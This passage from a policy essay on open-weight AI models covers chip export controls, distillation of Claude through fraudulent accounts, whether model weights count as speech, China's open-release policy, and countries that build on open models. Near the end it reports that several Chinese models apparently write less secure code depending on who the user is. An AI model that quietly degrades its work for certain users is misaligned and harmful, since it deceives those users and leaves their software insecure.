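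Chip controls act earlier, by making it harder to train a strong model at all. Amodei considers them the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States. Stout calls them expensive speed bumps, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Chinese models have caught up considerably despite them. But Chinese developers might have caught up faster with more chips, so their progress doesn't prove the controls ineffective. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Gomes cites one network that moved at least $160m of Nvidia chips in about eight months, or roughly 5,000 chips at $32,000 each.

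Providers can also make distillation harder. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He argues that the provider is best placed to detect this because it can see payments and patterns of questions. Better account checks would hinder new competitors less than a ban on the resulting models, although they would inconvenience some honest customers.

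### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a restriction on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government required him to get a licence, but a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion, but other courts adopted similar reasoning.

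Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. People can read source code, but even an expert can't understand billions of numbers by reading them, and weights mainly tell a machine what to do. He allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest regulation or when a restriction stops people from using models at all.

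An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a good claim to be speech themselves, which would make courts apply their strictest test. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a file whose main use is to run a program. But a model trained on human writing is unlike most programs, so a court might reasonably disagree.

The procedure matters as well as the definition. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends building free-speech protections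 into any licensing system. The Supreme Court required film licensing systems to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The same protections would reduce the queues that Sacks fears.

Disclosure laws could also face a challenge. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case for whether a state may compel AI companies to reveal information.

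### China's position

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, but so far it has allowed the major releases. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into this, because Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, customers and investment, and put pressure on American prices. Webster doubts that Beijing will end open releases out of fear of dissidents, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason.

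China's draft export list of October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The list also leaves out access to models through websites and programming interfaces. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights. But if a new model needs even a simplified licence before release, officials could stop it. A decision in Beijing could therefore shrink the supply of strong Chinese open models, on which much of the case for cheap entry now depends.

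### Countries that rely on open models

Most countries can't train a frontier model. Research cited by Gomes found that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips AI needs, and that the United States and China together have nearly as many of these regions as all other countries combined. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Governments can adapt an open model to local languages and laws, and keep sensitive data within their borders.

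The June order showed these governments the risks of gated access. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders push other countries towards Chinese models. According to an article in Just Security, restrictions on American open weights would do the same.

The House committees worry about dependence on China instead. They report that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, and that licences are already becoming stricter. Stout doubts that a company which gives its models away could ever raise prices enough to recover its losses. Such a company might try by demanding a share of cloud companies' revenue, as Moonshot has. A stricter licence for the next model doesn't affect copies people already have, so a tax office could keep using an old model for years, but a cybersecurity agency would soon need a better one.

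A country that adopts a model can also take on its faults. According to the Manhattan Institute, several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, and running them on local machines does not fix that. Governments that can compare and switch between open models from several countries are better protected against both hidden faults and a supplier's change of policy. American restrictions on open release would reduce that choice, and most of the strongest remaining open models would be Chinese.
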